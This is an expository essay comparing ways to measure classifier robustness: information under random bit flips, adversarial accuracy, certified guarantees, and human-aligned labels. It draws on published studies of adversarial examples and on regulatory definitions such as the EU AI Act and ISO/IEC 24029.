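Chen and colleagues report that Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified their whole argument, including the numerical parts. Mahdavifar and Beirami published a Lean version of their own one-bit proof and report that they also verified Kramer and Saglam's in Lean. These papers report no other check of one group's proof by another. Kramer and Saglam add that OpenAI released two more proofs on October 6. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement checked in Lean matches the intended theorem. But several different methods have now led to the same result,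 so an error in one paper would be unlikely to overturn it.

A companion paper by Vu and Tran (2026), *Stability of the Courtade-Kumar inequality*, shows that for p strictly between 0 and ½, only a copied bit or its negation reaches the limit.

The result doesn't extend to outputs of every length. Mahdavifar and Beirami use error-correcting codes to construct k-bit functions that do better than copying k input bits, for every k from 8 upwards. At k = 8, the advantage appears only when p is above about 0.27 and is at most 0.0003 bits per output bit. They conjecture that copying is optimal for outputs of two to seven bits. This would cover a classifier with ten classes, which needs four bits.

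### Copying one bit and taking a majority vote

This example compares a function that copies one bit with one that takes a majority vote of 101 bits, at p = 0.1. The right answer is defined as the function's output for the clean string, so the information shared by the clean and faulty outputs is the label information under random faults.

The copied bit changes exactly when that bit flips, which has a probability of 0.1. The two outputs therefore share

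1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

For the majority vote, count every 1 as +1 and every 0 as −1, so that the output is the sign of the sum. The clean and faulty sums have a correlation of 1 − 2p = 0.8. With this many bits the sums are close to jointly normal, and two such variables with correlation r have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π. That gives 0.6435/3.1416 = 0.205, and the exact figure for 101 bits is 0.203. The outputs share

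1 − h(0.203) = 0.27 bits.

Someone who saw the whole faulty string, not just the vote, would have a little under 0.4 bits of information about the clean output, still well below 0.531 bits.

Now let an attacker flip one bit. Flipping the copied bit always changes the output, so the copy survives on 0% of strings. A single flip changes the majority only if the vote is 51 to 50, and the probability of that is

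2 × C(101,50)/2¹⁰¹ = 0.158,

where C(101,50) is the number of ways to choose 50 of the 101 bits. The majority vote therefore survives any single flip on 84% of strings. The table adds two functions of intermediate stability.

| Function | Same output after random flips | Shared information (bits) | Survives any one chosen flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one bit | 90% | 0.53 | 0% |
| Majority of 3 bits | 86% | 0.43 | 25% |
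| Parity of 2 bits | 82% | 0.32 | 0% |
| Majority of 101 bits | 80% | 0.27 | 84% |

The copy and the two majority votes rank in opposite orders under random and chosen flips. The percentages in the second column give the same order as the bits, so measuring in bits doesn't cause the reversal. A fragile function can also carry very little information. One flip always changes the parity of all 101 bits, and at p = 0.1 the clean and faulty parities are almost independent.

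The number of flips doesn't explain the reversal either. At p = 0.1, about ten of the 101 bits flip on average, and the majority stays the same 80% of the time. If an attacker chooses which ten bits to flip, the majority is guaranteed to stay the same only when at least 61 bits agree, which is true of about 5% of strings.

Plotting a curve over many noise levels wouldn't help, because the theorem implies that the copied bit's information curve for random flips is never below another function's at any p. The comparison itself needs only arithmetic, not the theorem. Chen and colleagues note that Pichler, Piantanida and Matz had already proved that copying is optimal for the information shared by two one-bit outputs. The new theorem extends this to someone who sees the entire faulty string.

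### Whether an average can stand in for a worst case

The comparison supports the following argument.

1. A score can stand in for a worst-case score only if it ranks classifiers in roughly the same order.
2. When bits flip at random, no one-bit function carries more information than a copied bit, whatever the noise level.
3. One chosen flip changes the copied bit on every string, but it changes the majority of 101 bits on only 16% of strings.
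4. The information score therefore gives first place to a function that has no resistance to a single chosen flip, so it cannot stand in for a worst-case score.

The second premise is the theorem, and the third is a simple count. A critic can still object that copying a bit and taking a majority vote are different tasks, whereas a tester compares classifiers for the same task.

The reversal also occurs with a single task. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss. One input bit always equals the label, and 101 other bits each independently agree with it 55% of the time. One classifier reads the reliable bit, and the other takes a majority vote of the other 101.

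| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at p = 0.1 | Label information at p = 0.1 (bits) | Accuracy under one chosen flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reliable bit | 100% | 90% | 0.53 | 0% |
| Majority of 101 weak bits | 84% | 79% | 0.26 | 79% |

Both classifiers now have to predict the same label, but the one that a single chosen flip always defeats still scores better on random faults.

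The stability theorem by Vu and Tran implies that every function whose information is close enough to the limit is fragile, not only the copied bit. Such a function agrees with a copied bit, or its negation, on all but a small share δ of strings, so flipping that bit changes the output on at least a share 1 − 2δ of all strings.

The theorem is little help in judging how close the information must be to the limit, because its constant is 10⁸. At p = 0.1, it guarantees a δ of at most 5% only if the information is within about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ bits of the limit. Vu and Tran say they chose their constants for convenience, so the true requirement is probably much milder.

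Random faults can still yield a worst-case guarantee if the classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of each input, as in the randomised smoothing of Cohen and colleagues. The same reasoning applies to bits. If a function gives the same answer on a share s of the noisy copies of a string at p = 0.1, and s is at least 0.9, one chosen flip can lower that share to no less than 0.1 + 9(s − 0.9). This stays above one half when s is above 94.4%, so one flip cannot change the vote.

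For the copied bit, s is exactly 90% on every string, so there is no guarantee. For the majority of 101 bits, the guarantee applies when the winning side has at least 57 votes, which happens for about 23% of strings. That is far below the 84% that actually survive, but the guarantee is valid for every string it covers. It requires a separate measurement of s for each input, because an average over inputs would not show which ones are safe.

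### Deployments without an attacker

Many classifiers never face an attacker. Faults caused by rain or a worn sensor aren't chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses. The expected error rate under such faults is an average over the faults that occur, so choosing by a worst-case score can lead to the wrong classifier. In the coin-toss example, the majority vote has higher adversarial accuracy, but under random flips it is 79% accurate, while reading the reliable bit is 90% accurate.

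An average is only as accurate as the tester's assumptions about which faults occur and how often. Rare failures matter more when a classifier is used heavily. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces about 2.6 million a day, so a fault that affects one picture in a million on average occurs two or three times a day. An ordinary noise test on 10,000 pictures would almost certainly miss it. The method of Webb and colleagues could find it if the tester's distribution of faults includes it.

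Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose curves that show how a network's error changes with random input noise. They add normally distributed noise to each numeric input, scaled by σ times that input's standard deviation. For each σ from 0 to 1, they find the error level that the network stays below in 95% of random draws and divide it by the error without noise. For classifiers, the error is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

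They tested networks on five data sets and fitted each curve with a Gompertz function, which starts flat, rises steeply and levels off. The fits were very close. To compare the curves, they rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and computed an index, roughly the share of the noise range over which a curve lies below the others. A higher index is supposed to mean more robustness. The table shows the results with noise on all numeric inputs.

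| Data set | σ at which the error level doubles | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | Above 1 | 0.28 |
| MNIST digits | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The network for cancer deaths has the best index even though its error doubles at the lowest noise level. Its fitted curve levels off at about 242 times the original error, compared with about 2.2 times for heart disease. The rescaling removes that difference, so the unscaled curves are more informative than the index. But they compare different tasks, each with its own network, so they don't show which of two classifiers for the same task tolerates noise better.

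Levene and Harris average over all inputs before they apply the 95% level. They used 1,000 MNIST images, each with its own noise, so the average varies little between draws and its 95% level is close to its mean, not to the worst case. Robey and colleagues apply their tolerance to each input before averaging, which makes their score much more sensitive to rare failures. Levene and Harris did not test any attacks.

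Other researchers have compared noise and attacks on the same networks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that both kinds of error come from the same regions around an image. They use a geometric theorem. If a classifier errs on a share e of the noisy copies of an image, with e below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance of

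−σ Φ⁻¹(e)

of an error, where σ and Φ⁻¹ have the same meaning as in the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. A typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5, which is often about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Random noise seldom hits that error because almost all directions miss it.

Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors of trained image classifiers were about as far away as this calculation predicts for a flat class boundary. Training on noise and adversarial training each improved both kinds of robustness to some extent. Some defences that only masked gradients did not improve accuracy in noise, so Ford and colleagues suggested using noise tests to check claimed defences.

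Later work found that the connection depends on the kind of corruption. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training helped against noise and blur but reduced accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports that it could raise average accuracy on corrupted images if the size of the training perturbations was chosen well. In the house-number experiments by Galloway and colleagues, white noise did much less harm than deliberate attacks of the same size.

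Trained networks are thus less extreme than the copied bit, and accuracy in noise gives some evidence about attacks. But an ordinary noise test can establish little. By the geometric theorem, the typical distance to an error can exceed 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, only if the error rate at σ = 0.1 is below about three in ten million. An error-free test on 10,000 noisy images shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in ten thousand.

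## What fault tolerance should mean for a learned model

Adversarial accuracy counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label of the undamaged image, but that label isn't always right for the damaged image. In a deformation test by Galloway and colleagues, an algorithm bent an "8" until it became a legitimate "6". A classifier that labels the result "6" is correct, but its adversarial accuracy falls.

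A fault-tolerant system performs within its specification despite faults, so an engineer would look for the right answer in the specification. A learned classifier has little more than a set of labelled examples for a specification. The labels give the right answer for those images, but not for images that are warped, shifted or very noisy.

### Four candidate specifications

Under one definition, a fault-tolerant classifier should give the damaged image the same label as the clean one. Duddu and colleagues define tolerance of internal faults in a similar way, calling a network ε-fault-tolerant if its output with faults stays within ε of its output without them. This works well for damage inside the network, because the input and the right answer stay the same, but an input fault can change the right answer.

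One requirement is that the classifier give the right label for the image it receives. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) express this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* with a labelling oracle, a function that assigns every possible image its true class, or a "garbage class" to images that have no true class. In practice, the oracle is a group of people.

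*Lower confidence when the image shows little.* The classifier should spread its probability over the classes that remain plausible, or abstain.

*Degrade gradually.* Performance should decline slowly as faults get more severe, whatever the kind of fault.

The table applies each candidate to four inputs.

| Input | Keep the clean label | Right label for the image received | Lower confidence | Degrade gradually |
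|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" deformed into a legitimate "6" | "8" | "6" | Stay confident, since the digit is clear | Nothing about a single image |
| Pure noise | The buried digit, if there was one | Garbage class | One tenth for each digit | Performance may have reached chance |
| Digit rotated out of the frame | The original digit | Garbage class, once too little remains | Spread over the digits that fit the visible strokes | Slow decline as pixels leave the frame |
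| House number shifted until a neighbouring digit is central | The old central digit | The new central digit | Low confidence only near the halfway point | Slow decline, although the right answer switches quickly |

Keeping the clean label gives the wrong answer for the deformed and the shifted digit. For the noise and the rotated digit, the clean label may be impossible to work out from the pixels.

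Gradual degradation suits the rotated digit best because rotation removes the evidence little by little, though it can also change the class, since an upside-down 6 is a 9. Gradual degradation is a poor rule for the shifted house number, because a shift of a few pixels changes the label and a good classifier has to change its answer within that shift.

The model should give the right label for the image it receives, and have low confidence when there is no clear label. This specification handles all four cases. Galloway and colleagues adopt nearly the same one in an appendix. They expect their model to recognise any house number in Arabic numerals from a typical street-view distance, and otherwise to give a low-confidence prediction. They don't mention a gradual decline or a number of bits.

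Current networks often fail the low-confidence requirement. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, some of the resulting images still looked like noise. The images for each class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. Part of this gap comes from the method, because random noise varies in every dimension and small adjustments preserve most of that variation. Among 18 networks, those with higher adversarial accuracy tended to produce images that varied in fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' images varied in far more dimensions than real photographs.

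### Changes a classifier should notice

Keeping the clean label is a reasonable shortcut if every allowed perturbation is too small to change the true class. For an image x with true class y, Tramèr and colleagues define the limit as

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the oracle gives x + δ a class other than y,

not counting the garbage class. A classifier that keeps its answer for every perturbation up to some budget above ε*(x) must get at least one image wrong.

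Any single perturbation budget will either require a classifier to keep its answer when the object has changed or allow it to change its answer when the object hasn't. In one example, an ℓ2 perturbation of norm 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm leaves the bird plainly visible. A classifier should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second, but the norm is the same in both.

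A better distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem, because a program with that distance and one labelled example of each class could classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest example. So testers can't expect a formula to identify which perturbations preserve the label.

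A classifier is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the true class changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with an invertible network, which can reconstruct the whole image from its output. A few of the output numbers are class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first.

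The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet18, a standard design, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based search produced similar images for an ordinary, non-invertible network, with approximately matching scores.

Measures of how far the output moves rate this failure as perfect stability, even though the picture now shows something else.

The images in that experiment could differ by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the same failure within the limits on change that robustness tests use. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on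 a new digit.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of its digits and the researcher on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%. A model with a well-known defence had a certified accuracy of 87% at this larger budget. The model gave the original label for 96% of the program's images but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the researcher's images.

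The proof behind the certificate is correct, but the certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same even when the image has become a different digit and the answer should change.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared defended networks with an undefended one on the images whose human label had changed. At a budget of 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people on 51% of these images, and a robust one, Binary-ABS, agreed on 8%. Some of this difference follows from the definition of robustness, since a network that keeps its original answer throughout the budget must disagree with people on every such image. The experiment shows that a commonly used budget contains many of these images. But networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also agreed with people less often than the undefended network did, which the definition alone doesn't explain.

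### What people see in attacked images

CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to turn into another class than handwritten digits, but perturbations within the standard budget of 8/255 can do it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong.

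The researchers called an image valid if two of these four raters chose the original class, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently made the picture look like the wrong class. The other invalid images did not clearly show anything.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
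|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The invalid images account for 7.27 percentage points of the network's 26.29% error rate. Testing with the original labels therefore overstates how often the network misclassifies images, though most of its errors are real.

The study is small, and its raters designed it. The estimate for people assumes they would have labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly. The attack was aimed at this network, and an attack on a less robust one may produce fewer invalid images.

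Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) give good evidence for this last point in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used networks with and without adversarial training to design perturbations of larger photographs, then showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine categories. Perturbations designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When perturbations designed with an adversarially trained network had an ℓ2 norm of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

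A norm of 30 is ten times the budget used to train that network. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a typical change of about 20 of the 256 brightness levels per value. Smaller budgets can sometimes be enough. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a lecture audience agreed with the attacker's target class for two images altered within 8/255. The demonstration was informal, and the audience chose from a short list of classes.

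Other alterations are easy to see but don't change the class. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test with geometric masks laid over photographs, in which six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty while the accuracy of most of the models fell considerably. Whether people can see an alteration is therefore a poor guide to whether the label is still correct. *SCOOTER* (2025) found that people can easily tell authentic photographs from ones altered by attacks without a norm limit, but people can notice an alteration and still see the same object.

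Adversarial accuracy also doesn't show whether a classifier agrees with people about images outside the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust classifiers confidently classified differently. Sixty people chose between the two classes, ten per picture. The four classifiers used to create the pictures each agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority answer among the other viewers matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

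The classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50%, because each person chose between opposite answers from two classifiers and so agreed with exactly one. The result shows only that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the others. A classifier that matched people well could have stood out, since simulations by Reznik and colleagues put its expected agreement at 85% to 88%.

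Results for 17 other robust classifiers don't have this limitation, because the researchers didn't use them to create the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher adversarial accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

Human answers can also show how confident a classifier should be. If seven of ten people read a bent digit as an 8 and three as a 6, a classifier that reports 70% and 30% matches their answers better than one that is certain of either. A tester could compute the logarithmic score against people's answers for the damaged image instead of the old label. Reznik and colleagues collected 10,080 judgements for only about $250 in wages, at $12 an hour. But an attack produces different images for every classifier, so people would have to label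 each new set.

### The case for gradual degradation

The argument by Galloway and colleagues has three premises:

1. Adversarial examples are a kind of input fault.
2. A system tolerates faults well if its performance declines gradually as they get worse, and does so for many kinds of fault.
3. Label information measures a classifier's performance.

It follows that a gradual information curve shows tolerance of adversarial examples.

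Calling adversarial examples input faults assumes that someone has specified what the input should be. The specification in the appendix covers any house number in Arabic numerals. An "8" deformed into a clear "6" satisfies it, so there may be no fault. An "8" with an invisible perturbation also satisfies it, so if the classifier answers "6", the defect is in the classifier. Galloway and colleagues themselves describe adversarial examples as valid inputs, though Avižienis and colleagues would still class the attack as an external fault. Whether adversarial examples count as input faults affects who should fix the problem more than whether it matters.

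The premise about gradual decline is weaker. "Within specification" normally implies a limit, and a gradual decline may cross that limit early. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh compare systems to materials in *Brittle System Analysis*. They define hardness as the level of performance within tolerance and ductility as the level outside it. A brittle system may perform better than a ductile one until it suddenly fails.

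Suppose fault severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. One classifier has 95% accuracy up to a severity of 5 and 10% beyond it. Another's accuracy falls linearly from 95% at severity 0 to 10% at severity 10. If the application needs 80% accuracy, the first classifier is usable up to a severity of 5 and the second only up to 1.8.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* proposes a score for such cases. It averages performance over a probability distribution of perturbations and treats all performance below the minimum viable level as equal. The table applies this idea to the two classifiers by counting any accuracy below the limit as zero.

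| Classifier | Plain average | Limit of 80% | Limit of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 52.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Gradual | 52.5% | 15.4% | 47.8% |

The two classifiers have equal plain averages, but with a limit of 80% the abrupt one scores three times as high. With a limit of 30%, the gradual one scores slightly higher. A tester therefore has to know the limit and the likely faults before choosing between them.

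A gradual decline in accuracy can give operators time to react, which is probably the best reason to want it. But operators of a deployed classifier don't know the true labels, so they can't see its accuracy fall. They get a warning only if the classifier also becomes less confident on unclear images, and testers can measure this directly.

The information that predictions carry about the original label does not measure performance when an attack changes the true class. Suppose an attacker turns every digit into a clear picture of another digit, and the classifier reads every new digit correctly. The score still depends on how the attacker chooses targets. The predictions carry 3.32 bits about the original digit if each digit has its own fixed target, but only 0.15 bits if the targets are spread evenly over the other nine digits. A classifier that the attack fools into predicting the target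 every time would get the same scores.

Galloway and colleagues also claim that information curves reduce the need for people to separate mistakes from ambiguous images. But under the fixed-target attack, information also rises to its maximum if the changes are invisible and a fragile network assigns every changed image to its target class, because the confusion matrix is the same. The researchers judged that a person would probably agree with the target digit in most of their targeted examples, but this human judgement does not come from the curve.

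### The "test set attack"

A specification also has to cover ordinary images. Galloway and colleagues preferred the less accurate of their two networks, and they discuss the "test set attack", which Gilmer and colleagues raised as an objection in 2018. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary images, an attacker can benefit by submitting them.

They reply that designers know the test accuracy in advance and can tell users about it, improve it by collecting more data, or decide not to deploy the model. With adversarial examples, designers lack this control over the great majority of valid inputs. A high score on a narrow set of images can also create a false sense of security.

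The reply justifies treating the two problems separately, but ordinary errors can still do harm. An attacker who submits random house numbers needs about 10 attempts on average to find an error by their network, which is 90.4% accurate, and about 77 to find one by the best published network, which is 98.7% accurate. Users who know the error rate still don't know which answers are wrong.

Galloway and colleagues also cite a finding that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points when researchers drew new photographs from the same database as the original test set. They use this finding to question small improvements in record accuracy, but it also weakens their claim that designers know a model's accuracy before deployment.

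### Information destroyed and information left unused

To separate what a fault destroyed from what the classifier failed to use, let X′ be the damaged image and T the classifier's prediction. The uncertainty about the true class Y then splits into three parts:

H(Y) = H(Y|X′) + I(X′;Y|T) + I(T;Y).

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after perfect use of the damaged image. The second is the information in the image that the prediction lacks. The third is the label information.

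In the example of the faulty camera, the photographs retain 2.49 of the original 3.32 bits. The classifier that guesses a digit for every black frame loses 0.65 of those 2.49 bits, so it conveys 74% of them. The classifier that answers "cannot tell" for those frames conveys 100%. Comparing the classifiers with 2.49 bits is fairer than comparing them with 3.32, because it doesn't count the camera's losses against the classifier.

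Jacobsen and colleagues use the same division for undamaged images. In their invertible network, the unused part is the label information in the numbers that the classifier ignores. Ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't reward a network for using this information once the class scores predict the training labels well. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while the main network learns to make that impossible. They prove that the class scores then keep all the label information when the inputs shift, provided that the training succeeds completely and the shift meets two conditions. One is that the shift doesn't make the ignored numbers more informative about the label.

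For real photographs, nobody knows how much information remains after a fault. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that is easier to estimate. They fix a family V of predictors, such as all networks of a certain design, and compare the best member that sees the image with the best one that doesn't:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

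H_V is the lowest average of −log₂ q(Y) that any predictor in the family can achieve, where q(Y) is the probability the predictor assigns to the true class.

For example, let the label be 1 if two random bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Together, the two bits contain one bit of information about the label. A logistic regression only adds up weighted inputs, so the best it can do is predict a probability of one half, and the usable information for that family is zero. If a program first computes whether the bits differ and supplies the result as an input, the usable information rises to one bit. Processing can therefore increase usable information, even though it can never increase mutual information. This fits the experiments by Turgeman and Tirer, in which removing noise helped networks with limited training data.

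A tester can estimate how much information about the label remains in damaged images by training a strong predictor on them and measuring its logarithmic score on new ones. A classifier that scores far below the predictor is failing to use some of that information. Even a classifier that matches the predictor's score may be failing to use information that a better predictor could.

The method works for noise, blur and black frames, but it can mislead when an attack changes the true class. For example, an attacker might turn each 8 into another digit but leave faint traces of the 8. A predictor trained on such images may learn to recover the original label from these traces. A classifier that correctly outputs the new digit would then appear to ignore nearly all the available information about the original label.

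### Definitions in philosophy, law and standards

More general definitions of robustness leave these choices to the user. *Beyond Generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness as the relative stability of a "target" when a "modifier" changes in specified ways. For an input fault, the modifier is the image. Three of the four candidate specifications fit this definition, with the predicted label, the accuracy on the images received and the confidence as their respective targets. The fourth, gradual degradation, describes how the target's stability should depend on the size of the change.

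Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and their defences against attacks must address adversarial examples where appropriate. Providers must state accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article prescribes no metric for robustness.

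The ISO/IEC 24029 standards on neural networks define robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. They describe statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it, but don't set one score or pass mark for all applications. Adversarial accuracy, certified accuracy and label information could all serve as the measure of performance. A "level of performance" also implies a limit, which makes the definition closer to expected viable performance than to a gradual decline.
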